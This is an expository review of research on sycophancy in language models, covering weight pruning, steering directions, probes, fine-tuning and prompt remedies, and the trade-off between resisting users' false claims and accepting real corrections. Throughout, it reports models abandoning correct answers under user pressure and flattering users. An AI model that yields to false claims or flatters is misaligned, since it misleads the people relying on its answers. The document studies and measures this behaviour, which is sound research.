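If one process weighs everything in the prompt, disabling the parts of a model that make it agree with mistaken users should also make it less responsive to textbooks, experts and tools. Shapira and colleagues tested this on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They worked at the finest level available, pruning individual weights (the model's parameters) by setting them to zero.

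### Finding the weights

They chose the weights in five steps:

1. They took multiple-choice questions on school science and common sense that both models answered correctly, then had a user endorse a wrong option or doubt the right one. They kept 512 examples per model in which the model gave way. Half came from each kind of statement, and in half the statement followed the model's first answer.
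2. They gave every weight a pruning score, which estimates how much removing it would suppress the sycophantic answers.
3. They gave every weight a preservation score, based on 512 examples of behaviour worth keeping. Half were general instructions, and half were factual questions with no claim from a user.
4. In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores.
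5. They ranked the remaining weights by pruning score and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one in ten million.

The pruning score is an average over the sycophantic examples:

pruning score = average of −w × ∂loss/∂w

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the sycophantic answer, and ∂loss/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w increases. Setting w to zero changes w by −w, so −w times ∂loss/∂w estimates how much the loss rises. In an invented example, a weight of 0.02 with a rate of −5 has a score of 0.1. If the loss starts at 0.5, removing the weight raises it to about 0.6, and the probability of the sycophantic answer falls from 61% to 55%. Removing a single real weight has a far smaller effect.

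The preservation score uses the magnitude of the same product, because a large change in either direction could disturb the behaviour. Both scores treat each weight separately, so they can miss weights that matter only in combination. This affects which weights the method finds, but not the reported results, which come from the pruned models.

As a control, the researchers randomly pruned 1,000 other weights, matched for size, from the same matrices. They chose the weights without using correct claims or claims from outside sources, so the selection did not favour weights that help a model use a textbook.

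### What the pruned models lost

The table gives flip rates on new questions from the same two collections. For each model, the first row uses the wording from the selection examples, and the other two rows use kinds of pressure not in those examples.

| Model | Pressure from the user | Original | Pruned | Random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Belief or doubt, same wording | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% |
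| Llama 3.1 8B | Objection after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wish | 57.7% | 38.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Belief or doubt, same wording | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Objection after the answer | 38.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wish | 73.6% | 36.0% | 73.1% |

Pruning random weights changed almost nothing, so the effect depends on which weights are removed. The flip rate also fell by about 20 percentage points in both models on OpenBookQA, a question set not used in the selection.

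After pruning, the models also responded less to reliable sources. When a reliable source gave the right answer to a question Llama had initially got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before pruning but only 2.86 afterwards. The next table shows what share of this shift each model lost, for matched statements from users and from reliable sources.

| Statement | Llama, user | Llama, source | Qwen, user | Qwen, source |
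|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer | 50% | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| Names a wrong answer | 35% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| Doubts the model's wrong answer | 17% | 15% | 35% | 34% |
| Doubts the model's right answer | 11% | 13% | 39% | 41% |

Users and sources lost similar shares of their influence in every row, even though the researchers chose the weights only for deference to users. Weights specific to users would have reduced the user's influence and left the source's nearly intact. A larger truth margin probably does not explain this, because these figures measure movement, not flips. Flip rates also fell, so pruning did not simply flatten all the models' preferences. Uniform flattening would shrink the movements in log-odds but leave each model's first choice unchanged.

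Llama's response to bare doubt changed little, although doubts made up half of the selection examples. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that bare doubt depends mostly on different attention heads in the same model. Qwen showed no such difference.

The models mostly kept their other abilities after pruning. Llama's MMLU score rose from 57.0% to 57.7%, while Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. To test whether the models could still learn from examples in the prompt, Shapira and colleagues replaced the category names in two sorting tasks with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", and gave the models eight or twelve labelled examples. Llama's accuracy went from 90% to 88% on film reviews and from 42% to 43% on news topics. Qwen's rose from 62% to 68% and from 35% to 39% on the same tasks.

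Pruning therefore did not stop the models from using the prompt in general. But the check could miss a loss of several points, because each task had only 100 test items. Qwen also had little ability to lose on the four news topics, where guessing would score 25%.

Much of the sycophancy also remained. Llama still abandoned 37.5% of its correct answers, and a user's wrong assertion kept about 65% of its original effect. The experiment shows that sycophancy and the use of sources share some internal parts, but it can't show whether the use of sources also depends on the parts that produce the remaining sycophancy.

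### Choosing the weights again without any users

The researchers then repeated the selection with 512 examples in which the model followed a reliable source and no user asserted anything. If deference to users and updating from sources depend on the same weights, the new selection should resemble the one for sycophancy. The table gives the share of the 1,000 weights in each new selection that were also selected for sycophancy.

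| Examples used for the new selection | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, with new examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Reliable sources, true and false claims | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Reliable sources, false claims only | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| Trivia questions with no claim and no options | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Two random lists of this length would almost never share a weight. The first row shows how well the method reproduces its own results, which is the overlap to expect if the two behaviours depended on the same weights. The overlap between sycophancy and sources was a little under half that level in both models.

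The two sets of weights therefore partly overlap, but roughly 600 to 700 of the weights chosen for sycophancy were not among those chosen for sources. Some of them may contribute only to deference to users. Others may have just missed the cutoff, since a weight ranked 1,001st for sources counts as unshared even if it matters nearly as much as the one ranked 1,000th.

Pruning these weights had no consistent effect on other kinds of sycophancy. Average positivity in feedback on users' work or on arguments and poems rose from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Reversals of a moral verdict under pressure fell from 33% to 28% in Llama and from 54% to 52% in Qwen. These differences mean little, because random pruning moved some of the feedback scores by nine points.

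### Separate directions for agreement and praise

The lack of transfer to feedback agrees with an earlier study of the residual stream. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used sums and simple facts that the models could answer correctly without help. For each behaviour they computed a direction:

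direction = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Two different directions may still affect the same behaviours, so the researchers added each direction to the model's activity and measured all three behaviours. The direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in either of the other two averaged 1.0 point. The same pattern held in two smaller models, though praise was less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where its direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by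 7.9.

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are distinct. The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement seems to conflict with the pruning experiment, in which the models also became less likely to accept correct claims, but the two studies used different kinds of questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues used questions that the models could already answer, so a user's correct claim added no new information, and a model that ignored users would still have scored perfectly on genuine agreement. Shapira and colleagues used questions that the model had first answered incorrectly, so it needed the user's claim to find the right answer.

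The split between sycophantic and genuine agreement may simply reflect whether the claim is true, which these models were able to detect. If a model represents false statements differently from true ones, its activity will differ between the two cases even when the same process produces the agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty. Their main tests also attribute every claim to the user, so they divide sycophancy into parts without comparing any part to the use of a document.

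### Separable modes that use the same heads

How much can separate directions show about the machinery behind them? Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, put this to the test in Gemma 2 9B. They wrote 948 situations with some social pressure to agree, and ran each one under system prompts that gave the model different reasons for agreeing:

- warmth and a wish for harmony
- flattery in pursuit of approval
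- fear of conflict

The researchers subtracted the model's activity under a neutral baseline prompt from its activity in each mode, which removed most of the effect of the situation. Linear probes then identified the mode with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. A language model that judged from the replies alone was right 57.8% of the time.

Such a task may be easy for probes because the system prompts contain different words. The researchers therefore also induced the modes through the situation alone, and the probes were still 96.7% accurate. But the situations then differed between modes, so the probes could have detected those differences instead.

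The attention heads were much less distinct than the representations. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, and none mattered selectively for flattery or fear of conflict. Even the warm mode's most important heads, removed together, accounted for less than 5% of their layer's effect. These results point to a largely shared set of heads, although the paper's abstract refers to distinct attention circuitry.

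Adding the directions also changed behaviour much more than removing them did. Adding the flattery directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift that the flattery prompt caused. Removing any mode's directions from a run in that mode changed the output by less than 7%. Used alone, the two tests would lead to opposite conclusions about how much the directions matter.

The modes show that representations can be perfectly separable even when mostly the same parts produce them. Finding separate directions for agreeing with users and for following documents would therefore not refute the context-weighting account. The study covers one model, and its prompts assigned the motives, so it is not evidence that an ordinary assistant agrees for any of these reasons.

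### Can shared parts prove a shared process?

Shared parts don't necessarily mean that two behaviours are related, because models reuse parts for unrelated tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, Pandey found that sycophancy and judging truth shared 13 of their top 15 heads, but 5 of the 15 still overlapped when the comparison task did not involve judging correctness. Unrelated tasks, such as recognising sentiment or topic, shared four to seven times as many heads with sycophancy as expected by chance.

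An overlap is therefore informative only if it exceeds the overlap between tasks that share a format but should otherwise be unrelated. The trivia control in the pruning experiment does not provide that baseline, because it removed both the claim and the lettered options from the prompt. Either change could explain its low overlap of about 1%.

This matters because every test of users and sources in the pruning experiment asked for a single option letter. The shared weights might help a model switch to whichever letter a statement favours, regardless of who makes the statement or how good the evidence is. Two results fit this reading. Pruning reduced flips after wishes as much as flips after beliefs in Llama, and even more in Qwen, although a wish gives no reason to think an answer is true. Pruning also had little effect when the user pressed the model to change a moral verdict.

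Some evidence counts against it. The preservation examples included ordinary lettered questions, and the pruned models still answered such questions about as well as before, so choosing a letter does not require the pruned weights. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in Llama also work on questions without options, and the strength of each early head's effect on those questions correlated closely (0.85) with its effect on multiple-choice questions. But these heads may not contain the weights that Shapira and colleagues pruned. Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B, so a researcher could check how many of the 1,000 pruned weights belong to the heads.

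Social deference could also explain these results. In most of the source conditions, the professor's or textbook's claim appears in the user's message. A model that defers to whatever its user brings up would follow these sources too, and weakening that deference would reduce the influence of both the user and the sources. The tests also included tool results, which do not come from the user, but the reported figures pool them with the other sources.

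Gao and colleagues looked for neurons linked to false answers instead of sycophantic ones. They trained a classifier to predict from neuron activity whether a model's answer to a trivia question was false, and kept the neurons that best predicted false answers, which were fewer than one in a thousand. They multiplied these neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made six models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages and give in to users who challenged a correct answer.

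This extends the evidence to passages, which the pruning experiment did not include. However, compliance with harmful requests also rose, so the neurons may affect more than how a model weighs context. Compliance rose unevenly, sometimes dipping at intermediate factors, perhaps because strong amplification takes a model outside its normal range of activity. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never measured whether different tasks would select the same neurons. Their experiment shows that one group of neurons can influence several behaviours, but not that those behaviours normally depend on the same group.

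### An experiment that would decide

The pruning method could provide a more decisive test with different examples. A researcher would select weights linked to deference to users and add claims from other sources to the preservation set, which would protect the weights the model needs to process those claims. The user and the other sources would have the same stated accuracy and use the same verbs. The other claims would reach the model through a tool or a separate document, and the model would answer in free text.

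The researcher would then swap the roles, selecting weights for the use of sources while protecting deference to users. Both directions are necessary because a one-sided result could mean only that one behaviour is easier to disrupt. The table gives the main possible outcomes in log-odds.

| Pruning for users, sources protected | Pruning for sources, users protected | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
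| Only the user's influence falls | Only the sources' influence falls | Each has important parts of its own |
| Only the user's influence falls | Both fall | A common process, with an additional part for users |
| Both fall | Both fall | Mostly one process |
| Neither falls | Neither falls | The method finds no separate parts, which favours one process but does not prove it |

Selecting a control set of weights would address the objection about option letters. Chen and colleagues' prompts with swapped letters make a model change its letter without anyone making a claim. If weights selected from such prompts overlapped with the sycophancy weights by about a third, the overlap that Shapira and colleagues found would be weak evidence of how models treat claims. If the overlap were close to zero, responsiveness to claims would remain the better explanation.

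A smaller test could use the existing lists of weights. In Llama, about 390 weights were on both lists and about 610 were only on the one for sycophancy. Pruning these two groups separately would show whether removing the unshared weights also reduces the influence of sources. If it reduced only the user's influence, those weights would be the first good candidates for a part of the model that responds specifically to users.

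## What happens to useful updating when sycophancy is reduced

If deference to users is part of a general process for using the prompt, weakening that process should also make models worse at accepting good corrections. If the deference has a separate cause, a remedy could remove it without affecting how models use corrections. Flip rates can't distinguish these outcomes because they cover only questions that a model initially answered correctly.

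### Resistance and acceptance

In their comparison of users and documents across 27 models, Li and colleagues therefore used two measures together:

- resistance, the share of initially right answers that a model keeps when a statement asserts a wrong one
- acceptance, the share of initially wrong answers that a model replaces with the right one when a statement asserts it

Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right. A user then disputes every answer, suggesting a wrong answer where the model was right and the right answer where it was wrong.

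| | Stubborn model | Discerning model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept, out of 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers corrected, out of 40 | 4 | 32 |
| Right answers at the end | 58 | 86 |

The two models have the same flip rate, but acceptance is 0.1 for the stubborn model and 0.8 for the discerning one. Adding resistance and acceptance gives a rough measure of how well a model tells true claims from false ones. The sum is 1 for any model that adopts true and false claims at the same rate. If it adopts 70% of both, for example, its resistance is 0.3 and its acceptance is 0.7. The stubborn model's sum is also 1 (0.9 + 0.1), so it doesn't tell true claims from false ones. The discerning model's sum is 1.7 (0.9 + 0.8).

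The 27 models had an average resistance of 0.31–0.41 and an average acceptance of 0.78–0.90, depending on the source and the question set. Li and colleagues call a model impressionable if its acceptance is at least 0.5 and its resistance is below 0.5, and between 67% and 96% of the models met this definition. Most models therefore accepted claims fairly indiscriminately, so a remedy could raise their resistance substantially but could also greatly reduce their acceptance.

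A remedy that weakens every claim equally will reduce useful updating along with sycophancy. Suppose a model favors its own answer by 3 in log-odds, and a claim in the prompt shifts the log-odds by 4 toward another answer. The model switches, whether its first answer was right or wrong. If a remedy halves the shift to 2, the model keeps its first answer in both cases, so it no longer adopts the false claim but also fails to accept the correction.

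### Fine-tuning on true and false claims

Li and colleagues tried to teach two models to tell true statements in a prompt from false ones. Standard training used only plain questions. In mixed training, 30% of the examples were plain questions, and the rest included true or false statements from a user, a document or both.

| Model | Training | Resistance | Acceptance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
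| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mixed | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.18 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | Standard | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mixed | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.32 |

Mixed training more than doubled resistance, but it lowered acceptance by 0.21 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen. Li and colleagues call the trained models selective because both measures are above 0.5. The sum of resistance and acceptance rose in both models, so they became somewhat more discerning, but they lost about six points of acceptance for every ten points of resistance they gained.

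Standard training moved both measures in the same directions, although its examples contained no claims to resist. It also raised accuracy on plain questions by 10 percentage points. The models probably became more confident in their answers, which makes them harder to correct when they are wrong. The comparison is slightly uneven because the questions a model still gets wrong after training are likely the harder ones.

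In this test, true and false statements are worded the same way ("The answer is bank, I assume"), so a model can tell them apart only by using its own knowledge. Real corrections often come with evidence that a model can also use.

### Training against pressure and for evidence

In the 2023 paper that tested models on false sums, Wei and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer. The best policy on such data is to ignore the user's opinion, since it has no value as evidence, but a model that learned this policy perfectly would also ignore users who were right.

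*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how reducing sycophancy affects useful updating. After a model's first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. The researchers counted how often a model that had been right yielded to the pressure, and how often a model that had been wrong updated on the note.

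The experiment used four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In anti-pressure training, the preferred replies kept a correct answer when the user pushed back. Joint training added pairs in which the preferred replies updated on evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B. A good remedy would reduce yielding to pressure and increase updating on evidence.

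| Questions | Yielding, anti-pressure training | Updating, anti-pressure training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking (EX-FEVER) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

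On fact-checking, anti-pressure training reduced useful updating far more than it reduced yielding to pressure. On PopQA, it increased useful updating and reduced yielding, even though the training examples contained no evidence to update on. Joint training removed the loss of useful updating on fact-checking but made the model yield more on mathematics.

Across the four models, joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Three of the seven failures came from Qwen3 8B, which had yielded on only about 17% of its right answers before training. Anti-pressure training made this model yield more on every question set, which looks like a failure of the training rather than a trade-off between the two behaviours.

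The trade-off also appeared when Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred replies alone, following the method of Wei and colleagues, and when they tried steering. They found that the neurons and attention heads behind yielding and updating overlapped substantially, which was consistent with the pruning experiment. When they made the steering directions for yielding and updating orthogonal to each other, selectivity improved modestly on TruthfulQA in some models.

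Every reference note supported the right answer, so a model that copied any note would get a perfect score for updating. Some of the drop in updating could therefore come from greater caution towards notes in general, which would help if a note were false. A fuller test would also include misleading notes and measure whether the model resists them.

### What happens when a prompt tells models to be less agreeable

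Shapira and colleagues looked for the trade-off in frontier models. In half of their cases, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim it was then given was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed both users and credible sources much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. Some of Opus 5's apparent advantage may therefore come from a general reluctance to change its answers.

Because firmer initial answers could also explain that difference, they then compared each model with and without a remedy. The remedies for all models included two system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and mentioned no other source. The remedies for the two open models also included steering. These remedies reduced adoption of the source's position as well as the user's, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones).

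This is good evidence that the two behaviours move together, but a correlation doesn't show how much useful updating a remedy removes. If three remedies cut the user's influence by 10, 20 and 40 points and the source's by 1, 2 and 4, the correlation would be perfect even though little useful updating was lost. The source's claims were also false in half of the cases, so some of the reduction in the source's influence was an improvement. With only two or three remedies per model, the correlations rest on few comparisons.

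Flip rates for particular kinds of pressure show more selectivity. The reflective prompt asked the model to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing. The assertive prompt was longer and told the model not to change its answer just because the user pushed back. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

| Pressure from the user | No remedy | Reflective prompt | Assertive prompt | Steering |
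|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or doubt | 57.4% | 21.8% | 43.2% | 55.0% |
| Objection after the answer | 84.7% | 25.1% | 46.7% | 83.2% |
| Wish | 57.7% | 4.3% | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| Disagreement with a stated reason | 89.7% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 85.3% |

With the reflective prompt, Llama almost stopped giving way to wishes but still gave way to most users who claimed to have a reason. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern more weakly, with flips falling from 73.6% to 41.8% for wishes but only from 72.1% to 70.1% for reasoned disagreement. So models can discount some pressures without discounting all of them, which would not be possible if a single setting controlled how heavily they weigh context.

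Continuing to flip selectively is not evidence that either model would still accept a good correction, because the stated reasons were empty and always supported a wrong answer.

The reflective prompt also lowered Llama's accuracy on questions that contained no user claims, from 57.0% to 35.9% on MMLU and from 62.4% to 37.2% on TriviaQA. Its score on the harder MMLU-Pro didn't fall, so the prompt may have disrupted how the model replied more than its learned knowledge. Steering did little to reduce how often the model changed its answer after a user stated a belief, and it lowered the TriviaQA score to 21.6%.

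### Imagining the opposite claim

Bhalla and Gligorić also found simple instructions unreliable. On contested yes-or-no questions, they told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. With this instruction, Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 became more likely to disagree with the user.

One proposed remedy gives the model ten worked examples of a five-step procedure. The model states what the user's remark suggests, considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, consults its general knowledge, answers as if the user had assumed nothing, and then gives a final answer.

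In principle, this procedure can remove pressure and keep evidence. Suppose the prompt contains evidence that adds e to the log-odds of "yes", and the user's certainty adds s if the user favours "yes" and subtracts s if the user opposes it. Averaging over the real remark and its imagined opposite gives:

½ × [(starting preference + e + s) + (starting preference + e − s)] = starting preference + e

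The calculation cancels out the user's certainty and leaves the evidence. A model that writes out five short steps only approximates this calculation. The method also discards any value the user's certainty has as evidence.

It brought most models close to zero on the researchers' scale, where zero means the user's stance has no effect. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.06 when the user sounded certain, equivalent to answering "yes" 1.15 times as often when the user favoured that answer as when the user opposed it. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.37, or 2.3 times as often. Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to go against confident users, scored −0.37, so it answered "yes" less than half as often when the user favoured that answer as when the user opposed it.

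Bhalla and Gligorić checked for stubbornness by adding explicit evidence for or against the claim, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to it. This is encouraging, but they checked only one model. The questions also had no agreed answers, so the test can't show whether the model updated by the right amount.

*BeliefScope* (2026) compares instructions about evidence and pressure with general instructions to be cautious or firm. Responses to pressure and responses to evidence did not change in parallel. Telling models to update on evidence and resist pressure strengthened their use of evidence under pressure, most clearly in Gemma.

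### Evidence and room to reason

A developer can give a model better evidence to set against the user's claim instead of making it less responsive to the user. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether such evidence helps 19 open models resist user pressure. They took 770 claims from United States climate assessments and asked the models which of four confidence levels the assessments' authors had given each one. The user then disputed the correct level, sometimes by citing climate scientists who disagreed.

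Without evidence, Mistral 7B chose the right confidence level for 52.9% of claims under a neutral prompt and for 4.3% when the user cited scientists. Under that pressure, its accuracy rose to 38.1% with a description of the evidence. With the full context it reached only 58.6%, even though that context included the authors' own account of their confidence and so came close to stating the answer.

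Other models benefited less. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, adding a section on research gaps made models more susceptible to user pressure in some conditions. A user who says that a rating is too certain may seem more credible once the prompt lists what scientists don't know. Koneru and colleagues conclude that evidence in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will resist user pressure unless it has been trained to do so.

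Allowing models to reason before they answer may help more. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the measured trade-off between keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model may write before it answers. If the model can reason first, a challenge that contains no new information still prompts it to check its work, and it may then correct a mistake. Shapira et al. and Li et al. both required the final reply to be a single option letter, so many of their results may overstate the trade-off for models that can reason at length.

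A result from Li and colleagues also fits this explanation. They told Qwen3 8B, in its reasoning mode, to rely only on its own knowledge and ignore all statements from users and documents. Resistance rose from 0.45 to 0.57, and they report no loss of acceptance. If the model had fully obeyed, it should have stopped accepting corrections. Perhaps it checked the claims in its reasoning anyway and accepted those it found correct.

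Training can strengthen such reasoning. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that its training increased truthful answers by 31.9–46.4% over models under sycophantic pressure, while prompts asking models to verify the question or their answers increased them by only 1.6–3.6%. It also measures how often models accept valid corrections, which earlier studies of remedies mostly left out.

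### A law or a limit of present methods?

Some training improved both resistance to false claims and acceptance of correct ones, as on PopQA, so the trade-off between them is not universal. Even if a single process weighs all claims, it could become better at judging their support, which would improve both behaviours. Improvement in both would therefore not refute the context-weighting account, nor would losses from a crude remedy prove it.

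A sharper test would be to train a model to resist only users' unsupported claims, then measure how it responds to equally unsupported claims from other people and to well-supported claims from both. If the training reduced the influence of only users' unsupported claims, the model's deference to users would be partly separate from how it weighs other people's claims. If it reduced the influence of everyone's unsupported claims but not of supported ones, the model would have learned to judge evidence better. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses part of this design, with test prompts that embed pressure in a user's story, such as years spent arguing for a view, and pair it with evidence that either supports or contradicts the view.

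When a model cannot tell true claims from false ones, reducing sycophancy unavoidably reduces useful updating too. If a user writes only "I think it's B" and the model's knowledge gives no hint whether B is right, any change that makes it reject more false claims will raise its rejection rate for true claims by the same amount. The best level of deference then depends on the user. Keeping the first answer is usually better if users are right in 30% of such disputes, but switching is better if they are right in 80%, as specialists might be in their own field. A developer who sets one level of deference for both groups will make the model defer too much to the first or too little to the second.
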